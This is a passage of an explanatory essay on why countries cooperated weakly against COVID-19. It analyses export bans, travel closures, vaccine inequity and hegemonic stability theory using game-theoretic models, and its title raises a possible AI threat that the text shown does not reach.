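# Why countries cooperated so little against COVID-19, and whether the same would happen with a shared AI threat

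## What did countries need from one another, and why is cooperation hard?

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan to almost every country in the first months of 2020. The virus that causes it, SARS-CoV-2, was new, so no country had a vaccine or a proven treatment. News of the outbreak reached the outside world in late December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. By late April, there were about 3 million cases and more than 200,000 deaths. *What International Relations Tells Us about COVID-19* (Busby, 2020) described the world's response as "shambolic and largely uncoordinated".

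Scholars of international relations still disagree about why governments cooperated so little against the same virus. The answer matters beyond disease because other dangers, possibly including advanced AI, may also threaten every country at once.

### The tasks and the main actors

A country where a new disease appears has to report it early so that others can start preparing. Laboratories then need samples of the virus and its genetic sequence to design tests and vaccines. Hospitals need masks, ventilators and medicines, whose supply chains cross many borders, so exporting countries have to keep selling them even while their own citizens are frightened. In the first months, about 80 governments restricted such exports instead, according to Johnson's *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*. Governments also need common rules on travel, so that a country that reports an outbreak can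 predict how others will treat it, but about 160 banned foreign travellers against the WHO's advice. Countries also need someone to develop a vaccine and someone to get doses to people everywhere, including those in countries that can neither make nor afford them.

Several bodies had a part in this work. The WHO has 194 member states, which fund it and decide how much power it has. The 2005 International Health Regulations (IHR), which applied when the pandemic began, require those members to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. Gavi is a public-private alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds the development of new ones. In April 2020 the WHO and its partners launched the ACT-Accelerator to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, aimed to buy doses for rich and poor countries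 together. The UN Security Council can pass binding resolutions on threats to peace, but the United States and China can each veto them. The United States also mattered as the WHO's largest funder, and China as the place where the outbreak began.

### What counts as cooperation

The usual definition of cooperation in international relations comes from Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) and is stricter than the everyday sense of getting along. Governments cooperate when they change what they would otherwise do so that each other's aims are better met. Keohane distinguishes this from harmony, in which governments happen to help each other by pursuing their own interests, without adjusting anything, and from discord, in which they see each other's policies as obstacles and make no attempt to adjust.

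Much of what looked like joint action in 2020 was not cooperation in this sense, because governments can impose the same lockdown in the same week without adjusting their policies for one another. Many governments watched South Korea's handling of the virus and borrowed from it. Welsh (2022), in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, treats this as policy borrowing, in which officials learned from one another, often from public sources and without much contact, but nobody altered a policy for a partner's sake.

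Under Keohane's definition, cooperation is also a response to actual or possible conflict, because governments whose policies already fit together have nothing to negotiate. His example is trade between friendly countries. All of them would gain from open markets, but each government protects politically influential industries at home, which harms other countries. A government that bans mask exports has much the same motive.

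### Public goods and free riding

Some of the benefits at stake were public goods, which nobody can be shut out of and which one user's enjoyment does not reduce. *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024), a chapter from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), uses the Pythagorean theorem as an example, since nobody can stop a builder from applying it and her use leaves just as much for everyone else. Eradicating a disease is also a public good. Smallpox is gone both for countries that paid for the campaign and for those that did not. By one estimate, the benefits are more than 100 times the cost.

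When a benefit reaches every country, each government is tempted to free ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If enough governments do this, countries get too little of the good, or none, even though every government wanted it.

This temptation can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor questions two robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Two rich countries, A and B, could face a similar choice. Each can pay 3 units into a fund that vaccinates people in poorer countries, and each payment brings both A and B a benefit worth 2, through fewer imported cases and healthier trade. In each cell of the table below, the first number is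 A's net result and the second is B's.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not pay | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 2 by keeping its money and only 1 by paying. If B does not pay, A gets 0 by keeping its money and loses 1 by paying. So A keeps its money in either case, B reasons the same way, and both finish with 0 when they could each have had 1. Whatever the exact figures, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Promises alone do not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it fully trusts the other. Repetition can help, because it lets each player reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

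In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident the other will, and to defect if it is not. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argue that virus control is close to an assurance game because a careful country remains exposed to outbreaks in a careless one. They discuss an experiment in which players choose one of seven levels of effort and the lowest choice in the group sets everyone's benefit. These are the payoffs for two players who can choose only the highest or lowest level:

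| | B makes a high effort | B makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| A makes a high effort | 130, 130 | 10, 70 |
| A makes a low effort | 70, 10 | 70, 70 |

Here a country gains nothing by cheating a partner who cooperates, because it would get 70 instead of 130. But a country that makes the effort alone gets only 10, while low effort brings 70 whatever the other country does. With these payoffs, A should make the effort if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Now suppose there are eight countries and all must make the effort for any to get 130. A should then make the effort only if it thinks there is a better than 50 percent chance that all seven others will. If they decide independently, each must be about 91 percent likely to make the effort. With 194 countries, the required likelihood would be higher still.

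Laboratory results fit that arithmetic. When groups play the seven-level version repeatedly, Caparrós and Finus report, the lowest choice soon falls close to 1 and the average ends up below 2. The players have identical interests and could all earn 130, but they drift to the worst stable outcome because each allows for the chance that someone else will choose a lower level. Real governments can talk, sign treaties and send inspectors, which most of these players could not, so the experiments illustrate a risk more than they predict what governments will do.

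Both tables also treat the players as equals, but countries differ. Caparrós and Finus show that when countries face different costs and benefits from control, even those that trust each other perfectly will do only as much as the least willing member wants, unless the others pay it to do more. Welsh doubts that free riding is the main problem in pandemics. Poor countries do receive outbreak warnings that rich countries largely finance, but a government can do little with a warning if it lacks the laboratories, drugs or hospital beds to act on it. Rich countries can do a lot to protect themselves whatever happens elsewhere. Welsh therefore thinks the hardest dispute is over who bears the costs of preparedness and who gets the benefits.

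### Three ways contributions add up

Which of these difficulties arises depends on how national efforts combine. Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The world gets 16 if the efforts add up, 2 if the result depends on the weakest effort, and 9 if it depends on the strongest. One more unit from the middle country would raise the total to 17 but leave the other two results unchanged, so whether a contribution helps depends on the task.

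When the result depends on countries' combined effort, they tend to free ride, because one country's contribution can replace another's. Slowing a virus that already circulates widely is mostly this kind of task, since each infection a country prevents means fewer cases to export and fewer chances for a new variant to arise. UNDP, like Caparrós and Finus, instead classes virus control as a whole as a task that depends on the weakest member, because an outbreak anywhere endangers everyone. That fits the early days, when the world might still have eradicated the virus, better than it fits 2021. Sandler (2020) also allows for a "weaker-link" type, in which the smallest efforts count most but the others still add something. This is probably the closest description of a pandemic once the virus is widespread.

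Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest country. Two of the three wild types of poliovirus are extinct, but the third was still circulating in a few small areas of Afghanistan and Pakistan when UNDP published its chapter, so the campaign had to continue. Detecting a new disease also depends on the weakest country, because the disease can appear wherever people are least able to spot it. Some countries may be unable to do their part. In late March 2020, for example, 30 percent of countries had no national plan for COVID-19. A country may also choose not to report what it finds. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, several high-income countries responded by banning flights from there, which gave any government watching a reason to report more slowly next time.

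Rich countries can strengthen a weak member with money and equipment, but this brings back the free-rider problem. Each rich country wants the weak one to have better laboratories but would prefer that another rich country paid for them. UNDP adds that the problem may grow with the number of rich countries, because each then has more others that might pay instead.

Tasks that depend on the best single effort have better prospects. Once one laboratory had published the virus's genome, every laboratory in the world could use it. Vaccine development went well for the same reason, and because the countries with the scientists and the money badly wanted a vaccine. The US drug regulator authorised a first vaccine on 11 December 2020, although development and approval normally take five to ten years. But everyone depends on the few countries able to do such tasks. If the only capable country does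 not care to act, no other country can make up for it, and if several act without talking to each other, they may duplicate work.

The same test sorts all six tasks, although for travel rules and medical goods the fit is looser.

| Task | What decides the result | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting outbreaks early | The weakest member | One government cannot detect the disease, or fears travel bans |
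| Sharing samples and sequences | The best single effort | The country that has the virus first holds the material back |
| Keeping medical goods moving | The total | Each exporter keeps stock at home and hopes others go on selling |
| Coordinating travel rules | The weakest member | A few bans are enough to punish a country for reporting |
| Developing vaccines | The best single effort | The able are unwilling, or duplicate each other's work |
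| Paying to distribute vaccines | The total | Each rich government waits for the others to give |

### Why a dose is not a public good

During 2020 many political leaders and health groups called for COVID-19 vaccines to be global public goods. Under the strict definition of a public good, which goes back to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson, a dose of vaccine is a private good, because only one person can use it and its owner can refuse to hand it over. However, any number of factories can use the knowledge of how to make the vaccine at once, though patents and secrecy can keep them from doing so. The drop in transmission that follows vaccination is also partly a public good, because it protects people who were never vaccinated.

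Samuelson's definition of a public good helps predict how countries behave, though Developing Economics' *The Use and Abuse of the Phrase Global Public Good* (2020) objects that it is at times an obstacle to supplying things that societies badly need. The objection is fair as a complaint about politics, since governments can choose to hand out a private good free to all. But countries are tempted to wait for others to pay for a true public good, whereas they are tempted to pay early for scarce doses to get to the front of the queue. The United States spent $29.2 billion of public money on buying vaccines up to March 2022, and $2.2 billion on supporting clinical trials. Advance orders from rich countries gave companies the confidence to develop vaccines at great speed, and gave those countries first claim on the output.

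### Five rival explanations

The games treat each country as a single player with clear goals. Governments, however, answer to voters, and *Mobilizing domestic support for international vaccine solidarity* traces part of the vaccine shortfall abroad to electoral incentives to favour demand at home. Accordingly, some scholars look to relations between states to explain why countries cooperated so little in 2020, while others look to politics within them.

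According to hegemonic stability theory, international cooperation depends on a leading power that is able and willing to supply public goods and to press others to contribute. On this account, the pandemic response lacked such a power. Other scholars point to nationalist populism, a politics that sets a pure people, defined by nation, against a corrupt elite. They argue that nationalist populist governments resist foreign experts and international bodies. Scholars who stress relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival, suggest that the United States and China each held back for fear that the other would benefit more. Another explanation is that leaders needed to escape blame at home. *Are Populist Leaders Creating the Conditions for the Spread of COVID-19?* (McKee, Gugushvili and colleagues, 2020) describes populist leaders who blamed immigrants and the Chinese government.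 A leader who benefits from accusing a foreign government has less reason to work with it. The institutional explanation is that the WHO was too weak to make states comply and that global health had become a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with none ranked above the rest.

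## Was cooperation against COVID-19 really weak?

All five explanations assume that cooperation was weak, but whether it was depends on the comparison. Almost any international effort looks poor compared with the best response governments could have managed. Compared with earlier crises, cooperation was weak only if governments did worse than they usually do. Even a late loan or a small shipment of vaccine counts as a success if the alternative is every government acting alone.

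These yardsticks are all hard to apply. A critic can always imagine a better response, so it is fairer to ask whether governments did what they had promised. Comparisons with earlier crises are difficult because governments faced different tasks in them. Nobody knows what would have happened without any cooperation, so we have to guess from what particular schemes added.

### Export bans between allies

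In early March 2020 Italy had more COVID-19 deaths than any other country in the European Union, and other member states were restricting the supply of masks to other countries. Germany had banned exports of masks and gloves, France had requisitioned its entire stock, and the Czech Republic was blocking some exports. When EU health ministers met on 6 March, at least 148 people had died in Italy and smaller member states were protesting, according to Medical Xpress' *EU ministers urge members to share anti-virus gear* (2020). The curbs came mainly from countries that make the equipment, including Germany, France, Poland, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic, according to Mayer Brown's *EU and EU Member States Impose COVID-19-Related Export Restrictions* (2020). The monitoring group Global Trade Alert records that Italy itself had begun requiring licences to export protective equipment on 26 February.

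Neither populism nor great-power rivalry can explain why Germany kept its masks from Italy, though both may have made things worse elsewhere. Scholars often class the Polish and Czech governments of the time as populist, but not Angela Merkel's Germany or Emmanuel Macron's France. Germany and Italy were not great-power rivals. The countries involved share a single market, and most of them belong to the same military alliance.

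The bans inside Europe were brief. Germany's ran from 4 to 11 March, according to Global Trade Alert's *Germany*, and a licensing requirement replaced it the next day. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then replaced the national controls with a common scheme that required licences for exports leaving the EU, so members settled their dispute partly at the expense of countries outside it. On 20 March the EU exempted Switzerland, Norway and its other close trading partners.

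By then the practice had spread. Bruegel's *What the EU should do and not do on trade* (2020) counted 54 governments with curbs on medical exports on 21 March. A month later, the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of international trade, counted 80 countries and customs territories in *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), a figure that Johnson and many others have used since. The WTO's total includes all 27 EU members separately, and it falls to 54 if the EU is counted once. The lower total is a better measure of how many authorities decided to restrict exports, although several EU members also had curbs of their own.

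Most of these measures were probably legal. WTO rules generally forbid export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve a critical shortage of essential products. Governments more clearly broke their promise to be transparent. On 30 March trade ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, promised that any emergency measures would be "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary". Three weeks later only 13 WTO members, again counting the EU once, had formally notified the organisation of new restrictions. A hospital looking for masks could not easily find out which countries were still selling them. Welsh also points out that the G20 did not call for an end to the bans, some of which its own members had imposed.

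Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues (2022), in *Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis*, searched government websites, news reports and other sources in many languages and found far more trade measures than governments had reported. The table gives their figures for how much trade in medical goods the curbs affected.

| 2020 | Export curbs in force, mid-month | Measures easing imports, mid-month | Share of world medical trade under export curbs, end of month |
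|---|---|---|---|
| February | 6 | 13 | 1.4% |
| March | 49 | 24 | 6.4% |
| April | 120 | 141 | 7.4% |
| May | 126 | 170 | 4.6% |
| September | 114 | 183 | 4.3% |

Even at the April peak, more than 90 percent of medical trade (measured at 2019 values) was free of these curbs. But outright bans affected 40 percent of world exports of protective equipment, which hospitals desperately needed. Evenett and colleagues estimate that bans raised the price of such equipment by about 18 percent, and of face masks by 22 percent. They calculated these figures from the share of exports under a ban and how strongly importers usually respond to prices. They did not observe actual prices or account for how long each ban lasted, so the estimates are rough.

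By May, the measures that eased imports comfortably outnumbered the export curbs, but they required no cooperation. A government that scraps its tariff on masks during a shortage is helping itself, and foreign sellers happen to gain, which Keohane calls harmony. Brazil, China, India, South Africa and the United States all eased medical imports while restricting exports, as one would expect of governments trying to bring in scarce goods and keep them. Australia, Chile and New Zealand only eased imports, so a frightened government did not have to restrict exports.

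### Closed borders and a stalled resolution

Johnson's figure of about 160 countries banning foreign travellers is close to a count by the UN's tourism agency, UNWTO. On 27 April 2020, 156 of the world's 217 destinations (countries and territories) had completely closed their borders to international tourists, according to its *World Tourism Remains At a Standstill as 100% of Countries Impose Restrictions* (2020). The share was highest in Europe, at 83 percent, and lowest in Africa, at 57 percent. All 217 had some restriction in place, and none had yet relaxed one.

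The problem with the border closures was that each government set its own rules on its own timetable. The number of closures doesn't prove that cooperation failed, since closing a border can be sensible for the country that does it. *Global Cooperation During COVID-19* (Evans and Scott, 2020) records that the health ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had agreed to coordinate their travel rules. Little came of the agreement. The policy borrowing that Welsh describes was enough to produce 156 similar closures within weeks, with hardly any joint decision-making.

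The UN Security Council did not adopt a resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, almost four months after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic. Johnson explains that China insisted that the resolution endorse the WHO, while the United States demanded that it not mention the organisation. The resolution that passed backed a truce in armed conflicts. The delay probably did little harm to public health, since the Council does not supply masks or vaccines. But it shows that the two governments struggled with even an easy form of cooperation, which required them to agree on wording but not to spend money.

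### Who had been vaccinated

The results for vaccines are harder to excuse. A year after the first approvals, the world had used 9 billion doses, and low-income countries had received about 90 million of them, or 1 percent. In Western Europe 72 percent of people had a full course of vaccine, compared with 4 percent in Western Africa. *Legal Paradigms and the Politics of Global COVID-19 Vaccine Access* (Sun and Sunder, 2024) reports these figures and shows that the gap was already wide by the end of June 2021. Rich countries then had 90 percent of the doses they needed, while low-income countries had enough for 12 percent of their highest-priority groups, such as health workers.

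Rich governments had ordered far more vaccine doses than they could use. The EU ordered 2.6 billion from four manufacturers for 447 million people, almost six per person. Ordering too much made sense in 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work. By mid-2021 that reason no longer applied, because regulators in Europe and North America had approved several, yet governments released few of the doses they had reserved. The EU and India also halted vaccine exports for a time. In June 2021 the G7 pledged 870 million doses over the following year. Welsh cites an estimate that vaccinating 70 percent of the world would take 11 billion.

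The gap remained at the end of 2022, when low-income countries had given 34 doses per 100 people and high-income countries had given 212. Supply was no longer the only reason, because some health systems could not use the doses they received, particularly when donors sent doses that were about to expire. In April 2021, the Democratic Republic of the Congo returned 1.3 million doses to COVAX because it could not use them in time.

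### Was it worse than in earlier crises?

The most direct evidence is a survey of international relations scholars. Between 27 April and 4 May 2020, Jackson, Parajon and colleagues (2020) contacted all 4,614 they could identify at US universities for *TRIP Snap Poll XIII*, and 982 answered at least one question. Only 2.0 percent rated international cooperation on COVID-19 as very effective, and another 32.6 percent as somewhat effective. (Evans and Scott give 32.6 percent as the total, which omits those who answered "very effective".) By comparison, 92 percent thought cooperation had been effective against the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, 82 percent against transnational terrorism and 76 percent in the 2008 financial crisis. Only climate change was rated lower than COVID-19, at 21 percent.

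This poll measures scholars' opinions, and it has some obvious weaknesses. The respondents all worked in the United States and were polled in an election year. Two-thirds were Democrats, and fewer than 4 percent were Republicans. About 80 percent rated the US role in coordinating the response as "not effective at all", which may reflect their views of Donald Trump. But 63 percent rated the WHO as effective, so they did not condemn the whole response, and they seem to have held governments more responsible than the organisation.

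The timing is a bigger problem, because the scholars judged Ebola and the financial crisis years later, but judged COVID-19 within about four months of the first reports, before anyone had a vaccine to share or hoard. Most rich countries also had few Ebola cases of their own, so they could send help without competing for the same supplies. The poll is good evidence that specialists saw an unusually poor start, but we cannot use it to compare the whole response with those earlier ones.

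*Weak international economic cooperation in response to the COVID-19 crisis* (Ocampo, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about economic policy that September. Rich countries spent freely at home but cooperated less than they had in 2008–09. The United States vetoed an issue of Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset created by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that governments can exchange for hard currency. The G20 did not call for more capital for the development banks.

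### What went well

On 11 January 2020, less than two weeks after the outside world heard of the outbreak, a team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome. This went better than any other part of the response, but it is weak evidence of cooperation between governments, because Zhang's team published without waiting for official permission.

Governments can take more credit for emergency finance. By July 2020 the IMF had cancelled six months of debt payments for 25 poor countries, and the World Bank planned to provide up to $160 billion over 15 months. The G20 let poorer countries suspend debt payments until the end of the year. This was real cooperation in Keohane's sense, since creditors gave up money they were owed. But it was limited, because suspended payments still had to be made later and some governments hesitated to apply for fear of harming their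 credit ratings.

The reserve issue that the United States had blocked went ahead in August 2021, under a new American president. It was worth about $650 billion, the largest in the IMF's history, so Ocampo's verdict seems a little premature. But the IMF distributes reserves in proportion to each member's stake in the fund, so most of the money went to rich countries that did not need it.

Aid rose too. In 2022 a coalition of more than 60 organisations began a joint evaluation of the international assistance, with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as host. The evaluators found that governments and foundations paid out $126 billion for the COVID-19 response between 2020 and 2022, and that total aid reached a record. They also found that aid amounted to only about 1 percent of what the same donor countries spent on stimulus at home. According to OECD's *Effectiveness*, the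 WHO's response plan received 60 percent of the money it needed, the UN's humanitarian plan 40 percent, and a UN recovery fund that had asked for $1 billion just 8 percent.

### Did the system work?

The best case for optimism comes from *COVID-19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, in which Debre and Dijkstra (2021) studied which organisations had used the crisis to expand. They chose 75 from an existing list of the politically most important ones, read their websites for March to June 2020, and scored each organisation from 0 to 5.

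| Score | What the organisation did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | International Whaling Commission |
| 1 | Issued statements | Central African Economic and Monetary Union |
| 2 | Made limited use of its existing tools | WTO, which reported on trade flows |
| 3 | Used its existing tools in its existing fields | Southern African Development Community, which harmonised health guidelines |
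| 4 | Created new tools or took on new tasks | IMF, which opened new short-term credit lines |
| 5 | Did both | EU, which agreed to borrow jointly for a recovery fund |

Twenty-two organisations scored 0 or 1, 35 scored 2 or 3, and 18 scored 4 or 5. Debre and Dijkstra found that staff size mattered most consistently for how active an organisation was. An organisation with ten times as many staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond in some way. Organisations with a broad remit also expanded more than those with a single task. Having both the United States and China as members made no measurable difference, although Debre and Dijkstra call this a crude indicator of rivalry. They add that member states' delegates met so rarely in those months that the two governments may have had little chance to block anything.

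Debre and Dijkstra compare their result to the political scientist Daniel Drezner's well-known verdict on the financial crisis, that "the system worked". Most organisations kept going through the first wave, and some had more to do afterwards. This is a fair enough reply to people who were announcing the end of the international order in the spring of 2020.

Debre and Dijkstra warn repeatedly that their scores measure activity, not effectiveness, and some of their cases show how much the two can differ. In May 2020 only half of all international post reached the country it was meant for. The Universal Postal Union, which coordinates the world's postal services, responded with analysis, advice and a few small projects, and was placed in the middle group. The EU received the top score even though the president of its Commission had apologised to Italy for the slow European response. Failure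 may even raise an organisation's score, because one that does badly at first may be given new powers within months. Debre and Dijkstra note that the WHO gained authority after earlier epidemics because those epidemics had exposed its shortcomings.

The study measured activity from websites. Large secretariats have people to write web pages, so part of the link between staff and activity may come from better publicity. The study also ends in June 2020, before there were any vaccines to distribute.

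The joint evaluation did look at results, and the OECD evaluators concluded that the pandemic response did not meet most of its stated goals. This counts against the claim that the system worked, and it carries some weight because the coalition included the aid agencies' own evaluation units, which had little reason to be harsh. Their chapter on coordination, OECD's *Working together*, attributes much of the failure to what donor governments did outside their aid budgets. The same governments that paid for vaccines for poor countries also bought up the supply and restricted exports. Poorer countries also lost trade, tourism and money sent home by migrants when borders closed, and the evaluators thought the closures had probably made no difference to the course of the outbreak. They may have made a difference for islands that closed early.

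The evaluators still thought cooperation had helped. They judged that COVAX had largely succeeded in getting vaccines to countries sooner, although they had no model of what would have happened without it. They also found regional successes. New Zealand included neighbouring Pacific countries in its own vaccine purchases, and every country in the region reached its vaccination target. This shows that a government could look after its own voters without making its neighbours wait until last. But New Zealand was buying for small populations, so its example does not prove that the EU or the United States could have supplied Africa at the same time as their own people.

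### The verdict, task by task

Cooperation was weak where governments wanted the same scarce goods and where each wanted control of its own border. It was stronger in lending. The two great scientific successes, sequencing the virus's genome and developing vaccines, required less coordination between governments than people often assume. Russia, China and India each approved vaccines of their own, and the countries that paid for development mostly did so to protect their own people. An explanation of the weak cooperation therefore shouldn't predict failure everywhere. It also shouldn't apply only to populists, or only to the United States and China, because Germany restricted mask exports too.

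| Task | Compared with no cooperation | Compared with what governments promised or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting outbreaks early | Better, since countries did report, as South Africa did with Omicron | Poor, because flight bans punished South Africa for it |
| Sharing samples and sequences | Much better for the genome, thanks mainly to scientists | Good for the genome |
| Keeping medical goods moving | Somewhat better, since the EU reined in its members' bans | Poor in March and April 2020, especially for protective equipment, and better later |
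| Coordinating travel rules | Hardly any better | Very poor |
| Developing vaccines | Better, though national programmes did much of the work | Very good in speed, with little joint planning |
| Paying for and distributing vaccines | Better, because COVAX sped up deliveries | Very poor in 2021, when the doses mattered most |
| Emergency finance | Clearly better | Mixed, with useful loans but late reserves and underfunded appeals |

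## Would a willing leading power have made the difference?

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that a world economy in trouble needs one country to stabilise it. That country has to keep buying other countries' unsold goods, keep lending abroad during a slump and lend quickly in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914. But in 1929, he wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". In *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, Eichengreen and DeLong saw a similar lack of leadership in the European debt crisis of 2012, when Germany had the means to lead but did not think leading was its job.

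COVID-19 revived interest in the theory. In Duck of Minerva's *COVID-19 Breathes Life into Hegemonic Stability Theory* (2020), the political scientist Steve Saideman argued that the United States, unlike Britain in the 1920s, still had plenty of capacity to lead but chose not to. No other country had much ability or desire to take its place.

Kindleberger saw stability as a public good, so he expected countries to free ride unless one of them took on more than its share of the cost. Political scientists soon added a harsher version of this theory. Robert Gilpin argued that dominant powers build an international order to serve their own interests, and that it lasts until rising powers find they would gain more than they lose by changing the rules. A dominant power can also threaten to cut off trade or investment if others do not contribute. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) traces the history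 of both versions, which scholars usually call benevolent and coercive. In a pandemic, a benevolent leader would pay for vaccines in poor countries, while a coercive one would pressure governments that hid an outbreak or banned exports.

The best recent example in health, according to Busby, is American spending on HIV/AIDS. From 2003 to 2020 the United States contributed more than $90 billion, and toward the end of that period it provided over 70 percent of all donor money. It also got others to pay, because US law limits the American share of the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, to one third. Other donors therefore have to give two dollars for every dollar the United States gives.

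### When one country will pay alone

In the benevolent version, the leading power benefits enough to be willing to pay the whole bill itself. Suppose a vaccination programme costs 50 and yields benefits worth 200 worldwide. A country that receives 30 percent of the benefit gains 60, so it comes out 10 ahead even if it pays the full cost, and the rest of the world gets 140 for free. In general, a country gains by paying alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is 50/200, or 25 percent.

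Now suppose the largest share is 20 percent. A country with that share gains 40 and would lose 10 by paying alone, so no country does. But if two such countries split the cost, each pays 25 and comes out 15 ahead. The deal is fairly stable because a country that pulls out ends the programme and loses its net gain of 15.

| Largest beneficiaries | Gain to each | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One country with 30% | 60 | It pays 50 and comes out 10 ahead |
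| Two countries with 20% each | 40 | Neither pays alone, but each comes out 15 ahead if they split the bill |
| Two countries with 30% each | 60 | Either would pay alone, but each would rather the other did |

In the last case, having more leaders may not be better, because the country that pays gains 10 while the one that waits gains 60. Both may therefore hold out, and the programme may start late or never.

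The threshold also depends on the return on the investment. If the same programme yielded 2,000, any country receiving more than 2.5 percent of the benefit would gain by paying alone. Economists' estimates of the return on vaccinating the world were very high, so by this calculation the United States, the EU, China and Japan should each have been ready to pay. The theory explains fairly well why small countries waited for someone else to pay, but less well why all the large ones did.

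Part of the answer is that sending doses abroad in early 2021 made some voters at home wait longer for theirs, which the example leaves out. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, points out that both versions of the theory assume the good is public. A vaccine dose is not a public good, so the theory fits funding research or disease surveillance much better than sharing scarce supplies.

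### Does the leader have to be one country?

Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that this logic doesn't require a single leader. A group can do the job if it is small enough for each member to make its contribution depend on what the others contribute, like the two countries that split the bill. Snidal went further, with models showing that the decline of a dominant power can lead to a result that is fairer and better overall.

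The campaign against smallpox supports them. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed it during the Cold War, when neither would have accepted the other as leader. But Busby notes that the campaign almost failed because governments kept trying to pay less, even though it needed only a modest amount of money.

According to *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, several great powers can stand in for a single leader only if they have an institution that makes collaboration possible. The G7 was the obvious candidate in March 2020, but its foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States insisted on calling the disease the "Wuhan virus".

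A dominant power may also be worse at disciplining others than the coercive version implies. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) models two countries that can each devalue their currency to take business from the other. Each devaluation also damages the monetary system, and each country bears a share of that damage proportional to its size. Suppose a devaluation wins 10 and does damage of 30. A country with a tenth of the two countries' combined output bears only 3, so it devalues. Its larger partner could win the 10 back by devaluing too, but it would bear 27 of the new damage, so it accepts the loss. If the two were equal in size, each would bear 15 and neither would devalue. By the same reasoning, a very powerful United States might keep paying for a global health system while smaller countries broke the system's rules.

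Keohane's other objection was that institutions can outlast the power that built them. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), he criticized hegemonic stability theory for covering only the supply of international rules and ignoring how much governments want them. Governments want rules because standing rules and shared information make each new agreement easier to reach, so they have a reason to keep the rules after the leader has weakened. By *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), Kindleberger had come to hope that the habits of cooperation formed under American leadership might survive it, though he did not sound confident.

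History only partly supports the theory. Stephen Krasner, one of its founders, compared it with six periods of trade history from 1820 to the 1970s and found it explained three. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", although they still think the distribution of power matters. In their model, a very large leading state gathers a narrow group of countries that contribute a lot, while a smaller leading state gathers a broader group that contributes less.

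### What Washington could have done in 2020

In April 2020 President Trump suspended American payments to the WHO, and his administration stayed away from the launch of the ACT-Accelerator. The United States had provided nearly 15 percent of the WHO's resources in 2018–19, or $893 million, and was already almost $100 million behind on its dues. In July the administration gave formal notice that the United States would leave the WHO a year later. In September it declined to join COVAX, citing the WHO's involvement as a reason.

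The United States failed to lead partly because it was unable to. US hospitals were short of masks in March 2020, and China made about half of the world's supply, so no American president could have kept other countries' hospitals stocked. Washington also couldn't make China report the outbreak sooner. As Duck of Minerva noted, the United States tested so few people that it lacked good information about its own epidemic, which would have made it hard to lead even under a president who wanted to.

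The United States could easily have afforded to cover the WHO's funding shortfall. In early February the WHO asked for $675 million to fight the virus, and by 20 April it had received $377 million. The missing $298 million was about 1 percent of what the United States later spent on buying vaccines. Consulting allies would have cost even less, but in March Trump barred most travellers from 26 European countries without consulting the EU.

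The American decision to stay out of COVAX probably did less damage than critics thought at the time. Britain, Canada and the EU all supported the scheme, but they also ordered directly from manufacturers, and bought far more vaccine than they needed. An American government that joined in September 2020 would very likely have done the same. COVAX also raised about $2.4 billion for poorer countries by the end of that year without help from Washington, so a group of smaller contributors did form, as Keohane would have expected. But the money came slowly, and rich countries had already reserved much of the early supply. A large American contribution in the middle of 2020 might have helped COVAX order sooner, which would have done more good than American membership.

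### Could China have taken over?

In 1988 Kindleberger described the United States as "a faltering leader with no heir apparent". Japan and West Germany were rich enough to do more but showed little interest in leading. In 2020 the only plausible successor was China, which had done little for global health. Its compulsory dues to the WHO were about half those of the United States, and its voluntary contributions in 2018–19 were only about $10 million. The United States gave $893 million in the same period, most of it voluntary.

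China did more once the pandemic began. In May 2020 President Xi Jinping promised $2 billion over two years for the international response, and in October China joined COVAX. Chinese medical aid reportedly reached about 82 countries in the first months. Some of the tests and equipment that Chinese companies sold or sent abroad were faulty, which did not help China's reputation.

Saideman thought China was poorly suited to lead in any case, because a leader in public health must give other countries honest information and an authoritarian government's first instinct is to suppress bad news. China's handling of the first cases supports his view. But distrust of China cannot be the whole reason nobody followed it. When the Pew Research Center polled 14 advanced economies in the summer of 2020, a median of 61 percent said China had handled the outbreak badly, and 84 percent said so of the United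 States. The poll left out most of the poorer countries that China was trying to win over, so it shows only that people in rich countries admired neither power's response.

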